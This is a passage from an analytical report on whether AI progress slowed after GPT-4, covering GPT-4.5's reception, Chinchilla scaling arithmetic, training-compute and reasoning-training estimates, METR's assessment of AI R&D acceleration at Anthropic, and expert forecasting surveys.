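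Narayanan and colleagues believed the reports that laboratories had trained larger models and not released them, but saw several possible reasons for this. A training run spread over several data centres might have failed for technical reasons. The model might have been too small an improvement to impress anyone, or the developer might still have been trying to improve it by fine-tuning. Only some of these explanations would mean that larger models had stopped getting better. They called it premature to declare model scaling dead, just as they had earlier warned against hype about scaling.

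They advised people to stop deferring to insiders' forecasts. Several companies were close to the frontier, and some published their methods, so knowing about unreleased models put an insider a few months ahead at most, which matters little for a three-year forecast. The argument is persuasive about forecasts, but it applies less well to what employees said about Orion, because they were describing a model they had used. Altman's denial and Marcus's "stuck" were both predictions, which the employees' experience of one model could not settle.

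Narayanan and colleagues also predicted in the essay that extra inference compute would bring rapid but uneven gains, mainly where answers are clearly right or wrong. They noted that o1 did much better than GPT-4o in mathematics and physics but barely better in English. Reasoning models also still performed poorly as agents. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research papers' results from their code, the best agent scored 38 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 24 percent with o1-mini.

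They thought developers could fix this fairly easily, for example by giving models feedback from running code during reinforcement learning. The growth of METR's time horizons in 2025 suggests they were right about that. They were more doubtful about the long run, because reinforcement learning's successes in computer games had raised similar hopes about a decade earlier, and those methods had not carried over to other fields.

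OpenAI announced o3 two days after the essay appeared. According to Obsolete's *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, most big news sites did not mention the announcement, and the next day *The New York Times*, *Wired*, *The Wall Street Journal* and Bloomberg all ran headlines suggesting that AI progress was slowing. Someone who read only the general press that winter would have heard far more about Orion's problems than about o3.

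### Orion as GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Two former employees say in a Fortune article (Kahn 2025, *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*) that OpenAI had meant the model to be GPT-5, but that it never showed the broad jump in ability the name implied. Altman warned users that it "won't crush benchmarks". OpenAI's technical paper at first stated that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, but the company deleted the sentence a few hours later without explanation.

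The release confirmed much of the November reporting. GPT-4.5 was well ahead of GPT-4o on general knowledge questions but only slightly ahead on some other tests, such as solving problems in several languages. Marcus called it "a nothing burger", and many early users found it worse at mathematics, coding and logic than the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini. It cost 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o, and OpenAI was unsure whether it would keep selling the model to other developers.

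GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was the highest score of any non-reasoning model but about 5 points below o1, released nearly three months earlier. By then much cheaper models had also come close to GPT-4.5. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, from December 2024, was only 2.4 points behind. A company that had expected its largest model to lead by a wide margin had good reason to be disappointed.

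Orion's gain over the original GPT-4 looks better, at 11.4 points compared with 7.2 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in Epoch AI's December 2025 figures, although the GPT-3.5 score is uncertain. This does not contradict the reports, which compared Orion's gain with the larger jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But Orion's gain took almost two years, compared with one year for the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. If OpenAI had released Orion as GPT-5, it would have improved on GPT-4 by about half as much as the actual GPT-5, which was released in August 2025 and scores 24 points above GPT-4.

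GPT-4.5 did better in users' votes. In the February 2026 snapshot of the Arena leaderboard, it is about 157 points above the original GPT-4, so it should win about 71 percent of the comparisons between them that don't end in a tie. It is also about 42 points above o1, for an expected win rate of 56 percent. OpenAI had promised a model that felt more natural and followed the user's intent better, and people who chatted with it seem to have noticed these improvements.

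The reports about the other two companies are harder to check. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash on schedule, but nobody outside Google knows what score it had hoped for. Anthropic's next major release was Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, not Claude 3.5 Opus. Kahn describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the first released model to combine instant answers with slower reasoning. Both companies improved their smaller models but released no new version of their largest, which is consistent with the reports but also with a preference for models that cost less to run.

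### Slower pretraining and faster progress

The Information's article was about OpenAI's GPT models, as its headline made clear, and its opening paragraphs mentioned new techniques to make up for the slowdown. Readers who took it as a verdict on AI as a whole overlooked those qualifications. At the time, Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, called the headline technically correct but thought a casual reader would conclude the opposite of what he was hearing from people inside the laboratories.

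Both views could be right, as a comparison of three OpenAI models shows. OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, according to the DeepLearning.AI article, and Booth reports that people inside the company called o1-preview "GPT-4o with reasoning". The step from GPT-4o to o1 therefore came mostly from post-training and inference compute, while the step from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 came largely from a bigger pretraining run.

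| Step | Main change | Time between releases | Gain in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | larger pretraining run | 9 months | 8.8 |
| GPT-4o to o1 | reasoning training, more inference compute | 7 months | about 13.5 |

In the same year, two OpenAI employees, one working on Orion and the other on o1, could have honestly disagreed about whether progress was slowing. The frontier moved with whichever method was advancing faster, which by late 2024 was reasoning. The table does not fully separate the two methods, because GPT-4.5 had post-training of its own and the index is weighted towards subjects that suit reasoning models. On the Arena, GPT-4.5 made the larger of the two gains.

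Pretraining was still useful, because reasoning models start from a pretrained model and reinforcement learning works better when that model is better. By Kahn's account, Altman announced in February 2025 that GPT-4.5 would be the last model OpenAI made in the old way, and that GPT-5 would combine the fast answers of the GPT series with the reasoning of the o series. The November reports had correctly described the end of an approach in which each new model was mainly a larger version of the last, but this did not imply that models would improve more slowly.

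### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, two years after the Orion reports, the outside research group METR published a much more systematic account from inside a laboratory. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) described an acceleration. Anthropic let METR's researchers examine its internal data and interview about fifteen of its staff between 12 August and 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, and METR accepted no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

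METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It called this estimate very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

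The figure drops to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier results may have understated its progress at the time, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would make the comparison with them less informative.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current speedup, although other causes probably mattered in late 2025. Anthropic's models could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration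 over the next year.

The result is limited as evidence about 2022 to 2024 because its baseline starts in the month when Anthropic released Claude 3, which leaves out GPT-4 and the flat year that followed. A doubling since then can't show whether 2023 was exceptional. METR also lists an unusually slow baseline as one way its estimate could be too high. Progress across the industry seems unlikely to have been unusually slow in the baseline period, given the acceleration in Epoch AI's index during 2024, but Anthropic's own progress may have been slower than the industry's.

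*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that the public models alone could still be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. Unreleased internal models make that explanation much harder to defend, and the newest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Narayanan and colleagues had argued that a few months of inside knowledge matter little. That remains a fair point about forecasts several years ahead, but a few months matter a great deal for judging whether progress has sped up during the past year.

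Readers cannot check most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that the public must therefore rely on its judgement more than is ideal. It also disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

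As with the Orion reports, the public has to take conclusions about unreleased models partly on trust. But unlike the anonymous employees of 2024, METR gave its name, provided numbers with ranges and explained how it might be wrong. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff also had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so their expectations are unlikely to explain the result.

Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious than METR's. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading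 indicators.

A company close to a threshold in its safety policy has a reason to understate such a number as well as a reason to round it up for investors, so outsiders can't correct its statements simply by assuming that it exaggerates. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest earlier rate and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

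Public scores allow a rough check on METR's lower figure, the one for all developers. From the start of 2026 to 9 November, the best score on Epoch AI's index rose about 1.5 times as fast as it had in 2024 and 2025, close to METR's 1.4. METR used a variant of the same index, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. The 2026 period also ends on a new record, which makes the pace look somewhat faster than it would have a few weeks earlier.

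## Computing power, data and training methods

Estimates of the computing power, text and better methods that went into models offer a way to work out how much the models should have improved. This evidence is partly separate from test scores and insiders' impressions, which describe finished models. It suggests that ordinary training should have brought slower progress after GPT-4, and that reasoning training roughly made up the difference.

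### The Chinchilla scaling law

A developer with a fixed amount of training compute has to choose between a larger model and more text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 models to find the best balance. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to the results. It takes its usual name from Chinchilla, the model they built to test it:

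L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the experiments. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because the next token can't always be predicted. The other two terms make up the reducible error, one shrinking as the model grows and the other as it trains on more text.

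Training takes about 6ND operations, so with compute C the amount of text is D = C/(6N). The loss is then lowest when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The two terms therefore keep the same ratio at every budget, and must shrink by the same factor when the budget grows. If compute rises tenfold, N should grow by a factor of 10^(β/(α+β)) and D by 10^(α/(α+β)). Both terms, and so the whole reducible error, are then multiplied by

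10^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the original estimates, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, ten times the compute cuts the reducible error by 30 percent.

Those estimates were slightly off. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the results from the coloured points on a published chart and refitted the formula, getting α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, which raises the cut to 34 percent. The original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up. As a result, the original formula recommended about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected formula gives about 20, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues used to train Chinchilla and that their two other methods supported.

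### Returns per dollar and gains per year

Either version implies diminishing returns per dollar. A second tenfold increase costs ten times as much as the first and removes only a third of the error that remains. But developers have kept increasing compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. At that pace, the reducible error falls by 25 percent every year, and each year's cut costs 3.5 times as much as the last. The percentage cut would shrink only if compute grew more slowly or another input ran short.

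In absolute terms, the loss falls by less each year, and the amounts are small. For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.97, of which 1.817 is unavoidable and 0.157 is reducible. Ten times the compute would lower the total to 1.92, a drop of less than 3 percent. The typical probability the model assigns to the right next token (the geometric mean) would rise from 13.9 to 14.6 percent.

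Whether such a change matters depends on the task. Denain found in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* that most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP did no better than guessing on GPQA Diamond. Above that level, each tenfold increase in compute added about 12 percentage points. On the hardest MATH problems it added about 17 points, though results varied much more between models. Up to 10²⁴ FLOP, the loss kept falling while the GPQA score barely moved. Above that, each tenfold increase in compute added about as many points as the last, even though it lowered the loss by less.

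### Training compute after GPT-4

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so it took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, from the hardware and the length of the training run. That is 67 times as much in 33 months, or a growth rate of 4.6 times a year. At the same rate, the best models at the end of 2024 would have used about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimates are far lower:

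| Model | Release | Training compute, in 10²⁵ FLOP | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 | hardware and training time |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.6 | benchmark scores |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 | benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3.6 | benchmark scores |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 | parameters and tokens |
| Grok-2 (xAI) | August 2024 | 3.0 | hardware, training time and company statements |
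| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 | benchmark scores |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 46 | hardware, training time and company statements |

Epoch AI estimated a model's compute from its benchmark scores when the developer had published too little to estimate it directly, using curves fitted to models with known compute. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimates also can't explain why a model scored well, because they are derived from its scores. If OpenAI had improved GPT-4o only by choosing better training text, the method would still have given a higher compute estimate.

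The error can be large. GPT-4.5's scores imply about three times GPT-4's compute, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) puts the figure at ten times.

The conclusion that compute stayed close to GPT-4's level holds without these figures. Direct estimates put Llama 3.1-405B and Grok-2 at less than twice GPT-4's compute. Dario Amodei has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which rules out a much larger run. In October 2024, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* listed no model believed to have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

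The two models with direct estimates improved on GPT-4 about as modestly as their compute would suggest. On Epoch AI's index, Llama 3.1-405B scores 127.7 and Grok-2 scores 130.4, compared with 125.8 for GPT-4. Gary Marcus observed in April 2024 that several companies had matched GPT-4 and none was clearly ahead, which also makes sense because they had trained their models with about as much compute as GPT-4.

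Training compute for the best models continued to grow slowly well beyond 2024. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that most leading models of the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Grok-3 used about 22 times as much as GPT-4 but was not the best model of its time, so a chart of the largest training runs shows steady growth even though the leading models' compute hardly grew over the same period.

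### Chips, buildings and experiments

Later estimates support Jaime Sevilla's point that no known cluster could have handled the next hundredfold increase. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data suggest OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. This agrees with Epoch AI's estimate if the chips ran at about a third of their top speed. The newer H100 does roughly three times as much work, so a run 100 times as large would need about 800,000 of them for the same length of time.

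Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. Even a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about 48 times GPT-4's compute, would have needed at least 200,000 of them and probably more. OpenAI would have had to take those chips away from its users and its own experiments for months, which Josh You called "pretty irresponsible".

The supply of chips was growing fast, but not fast enough for such steps. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. A hundredfold step every two years requires tenfold growth every year, which You considers unrealistic. A step every three years requires nearly fivefold growth, which You thinks might be feasible. Chips' performance per dollar also barely improved until mid-2024.

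Constructing data centres adds a further delay. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre drawing a gigawatt of power, about as much as a million American homes, takes around two years to build. A company that started building one the day after GPT-4's release could have used it in the spring of 2025. Growth in the largest training runs was therefore likely to slow for a time after GPT-4, regardless of the returns from scaling.

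OpenAI used most of the compute it had for research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this paid for the final training of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. The compute used to train a released model is therefore a poor measure of how hard its developer was working on the next one.

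### The supply of human text

Larger training runs also need more text. By the corrected formula, if compute grows fivefold each year, the amount of training text must grow about 2.2-fold. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would use about 58 trillion tokens, nearly 200 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. The supply of useful human-written text grows much more slowly, so developers who rely on it must eventually run short.

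The formula can also show what would happen then. Suppose a developer has a well-balanced model, finds no more text, and puts all further compute into adding parameters. The table gives the cut in reducible error from each successive tenfold increase in compute:

| Tenfold increase | With enough new text | With no new text |
|---|---|---|
| First | 34% | 28% |
| Second | 34% | 18% |
| Third | 34% | 10% |

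Without new text, the error can never fall below 49 percent of its starting value, because the text term stays constant. A shortage of text can therefore shrink yearly gains even if compute keeps growing as fast as before.

There is little sign that a shortage of training text held back the leading models of 2024. Llama 3.1-405B's size and compute imply that Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, or 39 per parameter, nearly twice Chinchilla's ratio. So at least one company had more text than it strictly needed to train a model at GPT-4's scale. The limited supply of text was a more serious problem for larger training runs like Orion.

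Developers can also train on less text if it is of higher quality. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Bi and colleagues that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower for higher-quality text. Developers can also spend compute on producing text, by having a model generate problems and solutions and then training on the good ones. This puts more compute into each token instead of into a larger number of tokens.

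### Smaller models of GPT-4 quality

For years the best models kept getting bigger, from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and about 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. After that the leading models shrank. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) estimates that GPT-4o has around 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish neither figure, so Erdil estimated the size of their models from speed and price. By late 2024, OpenAI charged $60 for a million tokens of output from the original GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also produced 100 to 150 tokens a second, compared with at most 55 for GPT-4 Turbo. A model as large as GPT-4 could hardly run that fast at that price. Erdil warned that the estimate for GPT-4o could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but even then GPT-4o would be much smaller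 than GPT-4.

Companies moved away from Chinchilla's ratio mainly because chatbots became popular. The ratio gives the lowest loss for a given training budget but doesn't account for the cost of answering users. Once a company has hundreds of millions of users, it can save money by training a small model on far more tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives a ratio of about 1.7 tokens per parameter for GPT-3 and about 1,875 for Meta's Llama 3 8B. Erdil thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic also used distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one.

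Llama 3 8B has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters and used a little over twice as much training compute. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, its reducible error is about 7 percent higher than GPT-3's, though its ratio of training tokens to parameters is so far outside the original experiments that this is only a rough guide. Yet it scores 116.6 on Epoch AI's index, while InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with post-training, scores 104.6. The intervals around both scores are wide. If the difference is real, most of it must come from factors the formula leaves out, such as better training text, model design and post-training.

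Researchers call such improvements algorithmic progress, and usually measure them by how much less compute is needed to reach the same performance. Jaime Sevilla estimated in a podcast interview that this compute falls about threefold each year (AXRP, *37 - Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, 2024). As an example, he said that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, had just trained a model equal to GPT-2 for about $700. Karpathy guessed that the original had cost around $100,000 in 2019. By that guess, the cost fell 2.7-fold each year, partly because chips became cheaper.

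A good deal of the progress in 2023 and 2024 made GPT-4's abilities cheaper. A company that paid for millions of answers would have noticed the sixfold fall in price, but someone who asked the newest chatbot the same few questions every six months would not.

### How OpenAI trained o1

OpenAI has published few details of o1's training, but the general method is simple. The developer starts with a pretrained model and gives it problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions. The model writes several long attempts at each problem. Training then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

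In one common version, which may differ from OpenAI's, each attempt's weight is its reward minus the average reward for that problem. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure a weight of −0.25. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The developer therefore needs many problems that the model solves only some of the time. Over many rounds, useful habits such as checking a result or trying a second approach become more common.

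Reinforcement learning is a slow way to train a model. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right. Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on AI governance at Oxford, estimates that a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information from an hour of reinforcement learning than from an hour of pretraining. The method was still good value at first, because developers had spent so little on it. Ord estimates that it added only about 1 percent to the cost of training the first reasoning models.

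OpenAI's announcement of o1 included a two-panel chart of the model's scores on AIME, a high-school mathematics exam. One panel shows how the score rose as OpenAI did more reinforcement learning, and the other shows how it rose as the finished model used more compute on each answer. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord (2025) estimates from the chart that a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while the same increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. In log-odds, each tenfold increase in inference compute added about 1.4, and each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning added about 0.7.

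The new method was worth a lot of ordinary training. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that reasoning training let a developer use about a tenth of the pretraining compute for the same performance. Epoch AI calls this a rough figure and notes that it varies with the benchmark. Even so, it allows a crude sum of the inputs for each period, on the assumption that other methods kept improving threefold a year:

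| | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to non-reasoning models of late 2024 | GPT-4 to o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 33 months | 21 months | 21 months |
| Growth in training compute | 67 times | 1.8 times | 1.8 times |
| Better methods, at 3 times a year | 20 times | 7 times | 7 times |
| Reasoning training | none | none | 10 times |
| All inputs multiplied | about 1,400 times | about 12 times | about 120 times |
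| The same, per year | 14 times | 4 times | 16 times |

On a logarithmic scale, progress after GPT-4 should have been a little over half as fast as before it without reasoning training, and slightly faster than before with it. The difference between 14 and 16 is too small to be meaningful, given how rough the inputs are. (OpenAI has not disclosed o1's compute, so the table assumes the same amount as for Llama 3.1-405B.) But the gap between 4 and 16 is large enough that it would remain even if the inputs were considerably wrong. People who expected a slowdown because growth in training compute had stalled had a sound argument, but they could not foresee that a new method that needed little compute was about to arrive.

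### Whether the gain from reasoning could last

A new method that starts from a tiny budget can grow quickly for a while. Ord argued in October 2025 that this period was nearly over. The table follows his illustrative figures, with the cost of pretraining set at 1:

| Spending on reinforcement learning | Total cost of training | Increase from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (o1) | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 (o3) | 1.1 | 9% |
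| 1 | 2 | 82% |
| 10 | 11 | 450% |

Each row has ten times as much reinforcement learning as the one before, and Ord reads the charts as showing roughly the same gain in log-odds from each tenfold increase. The early increases added almost nothing to the cost of training, but the last would make training more than five times as expensive. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggests that its Grok 4 had already reached the third row. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind and might manage one more tenfold increase at little extra cost.

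Beyond that point he saw very poor returns. A hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, the usual step between GPT generations, helps about as much as a thousandfold increase in inference compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, so it would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute to match one GPT generation's step.

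Ord also argued that most of the benefit of reasoning came from longer answers, which a company has to pay for every time someone uses the model. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he took to be the model it was built on. He split the improvement into the part that appeared at equal answer length and the part that came from writing more:

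| Test | Gain at equal length, in points | Gain from longer answers, in points | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest problems | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Practice AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the reasoning model wrote up to 30 times as much text. Separating the effect of training from the effect of longer answers is informative about costs, but it understates what the training did. Ord writes that reinforcement learning taught the model to use such long answers productively. An older model allowed to write 30 times as much would not have gained 28 points, so that part of the gain required both the training and the longer answers.

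In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation, argues that rising costs per task don't necessarily show an unsustainable trend, because newer models also do larger tasks. Suppose one model does an hour's work for $2 where a person would cost $50, and its successor does four hours' work for $8 where a person would cost $200. The cost per task has quadrupled, but it is still 4 percent of the human cost, and the same step could happen again. Only a rise in that percentage permanently uses up some of the gap between the model's cost and a person's. Greenblatt suspected that most of the progress in 2025 came from models doing larger tasks without such a rise. His charts illustrate the distinction with made-up data, so they don't by themselves show that he was right.

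Ord accepts much the same test. In another essay, Ord writes that if agents complete tasks three times as long each year at three times the cost, they stay equally competitive with people. The two therefore disagree mainly about the facts. Results on METR's tasks favour Greenblatt's view, since the cost of a successful run near a model's time horizon has remained a small percentage of the human cost, with no upward trend across frontier models. Ord's view is better supported on GPQA Diamond, where progress is much slower among models that cost the same to run. This fits Greenblatt's distinction, because GPQA's questions have not become longer since 2023, so a higher cost per question means spending more on the same task.

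High costs also fall over time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten a year. To score about 27 percent on FrontierMath, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used only 5 million that December. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell by a factor of about three in eight months. A gain that at first requires expensive reasoning can therefore become cheap a year or two later, although this doesn't help advance the frontier.

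Epoch AI also doubted Ord's slopes, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis, the chart had few points, and later training methods may be much more efficient. In one smaller-scale comparison, a better recipe for reinforcement learning had more than twice the slope of a standard one. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports that in experiments totalling more than 400,000 hours of chip time, scores followed an S-curve as compute grew. Scores under any one recipe eventually level off, as Ord would expect, but developers can switch to a different recipe.

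Epoch AI also expected the easy gains to end. A month before Ord, it wrote that reinforcement learning could not keep growing at its current rate for much more than a year. Unlike Ord, it concluded that developers would then go back to increasing total training compute, with many more chips available.

By November 2026 the slowdown that Ord expected had not appeared on Epoch AI's index, where the year's gain was the largest on record. This is evidence against his forecast, but weaker evidence against his account of reinforcement learning, because he had assumed that pretraining would remain stalled and it may have resumed. Greenblatt, quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, guessed that Anthropic trained Claude Mythos with about 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly 50 times as much as GPT-4, and that larger or better pretraining accounted for much of its improvement. According to leaked information,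 Mythos also belongs to a new tier of models larger than Opus.

If that is correct, the progress of 2026 came partly from the older method that many people had given up on in 2024. However, Greenblatt based the figure on Anthropic's overall supply of compute, and reliable estimates for the newest models are scarce. A run of that size would roughly match the long-term trend in training compute, so it is compatible with METR's finding that faster growth in compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration.

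## Surveys, forecasts and public impressions

In late 2026, it is hard to judge 2023 and 2024 without being influenced by what came after GPT-4. Surveys and dated predictions help because people gave their answers before they knew the outcome. But they measure belief, which can change a lot when the technology changes a little, or vice versa.

### Researchers before and after ChatGPT

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences about when machines will reach various milestones. It ran one survey a few months before ChatGPT's release and the next seven months after GPT-4's. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) covers the earlier survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covers the later one. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a journal version of the 2024 paper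 in October 2025.

| | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 12 June to 3 August | 5 to 24 October |
| Replies | 738 (17 percent) | 2,778 (15 percent) |
| Where respondents had published | two conferences | five conferences and a journal |
| 10 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50 percent chance of full automation of labour | 2164 | 2116 |

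High-level machine intelligence means that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts used this wording in both years. It told respondents to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt, and to assume that nothing seriously disrupted science. (It first published the 2022 date as 2059, and small corrections to the data later moved it to 2060.)

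These dates come from an average of all the researchers' forecasts, not from the median researcher's answer. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to them. It then averaged everyone's curves and took the year when the average reached 50 percent. Suppose three researchers put the chance of success by 2040 at 90, 40 and 20 percent. The average is 50 percent, so the published date would be 2040, although two of the three think success by then is less likely than not. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

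The phrasing of the question matters even more. Half of the respondents in 2023 named the years by which they would give the milestone a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years ahead. The first half reached 50 percent after 17 years and the second after 34. This difference is larger than the 13-year shift between the surveys, which is a good reason not to take 2047 literally. But phrasing doesn't seem to explain the shift, because AI Impacts combined both phrasings in both years, and even the slower half in 2023 gave an earlier date than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. The wider sample doesn't seem to explain it either, since people from the two original conferences held very similar views to everyone else.

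Researchers did change their minds between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, but this is weaker evidence about the size of the year's progress than it might seem, because forecasts move only when something unexpected happens. If researchers had expected GPT-4, their forecast would have stayed at 2060 however good the model was. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the forecast moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060, even though GPT-2 and GPT-3 came out in that period. The thirteen-year shift over the next fourteen months therefore doesn't mean that AI improved thirteen times as much as it had in the previous six years.

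Of 32 narrower tasks in both surveys, researchers moved 21 earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year. The forecast date for full automation of labour went from 2136 in the 2016 survey to 2164 in 2022 and then to 2116 in 2023. The 2023 forecasts for all tasks and for all jobs were almost 70 years apart, although a machine that can do every task should also be able to do every job. This suggests that many respondents had no settled view of the distant future.

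### Questions about the pace itself

AI Impacts also asked a question closer to the slowdown claim. Respondents compared progress in the first and second halves of their time in the area of AI where they had worked longest. In 2023, 60 percent thought progress had been faster in the second half and 17 percent thought it had been faster in the first, according to Grace and colleagues. The typical respondent had worked in the area for five years, so the second half started around the spring of 2021 and included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

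If those releases had made 2023 exceptional, one might expect the share to have jumped from its 2022 level of 56 percent. It had been 67 percent in 2016. However, many respondents worked on robots, images or theory, where GPT-4 may have made little difference. The question also doesn't distinguish progress in one year from progress in the next, and it was asked too early to cover 2024.

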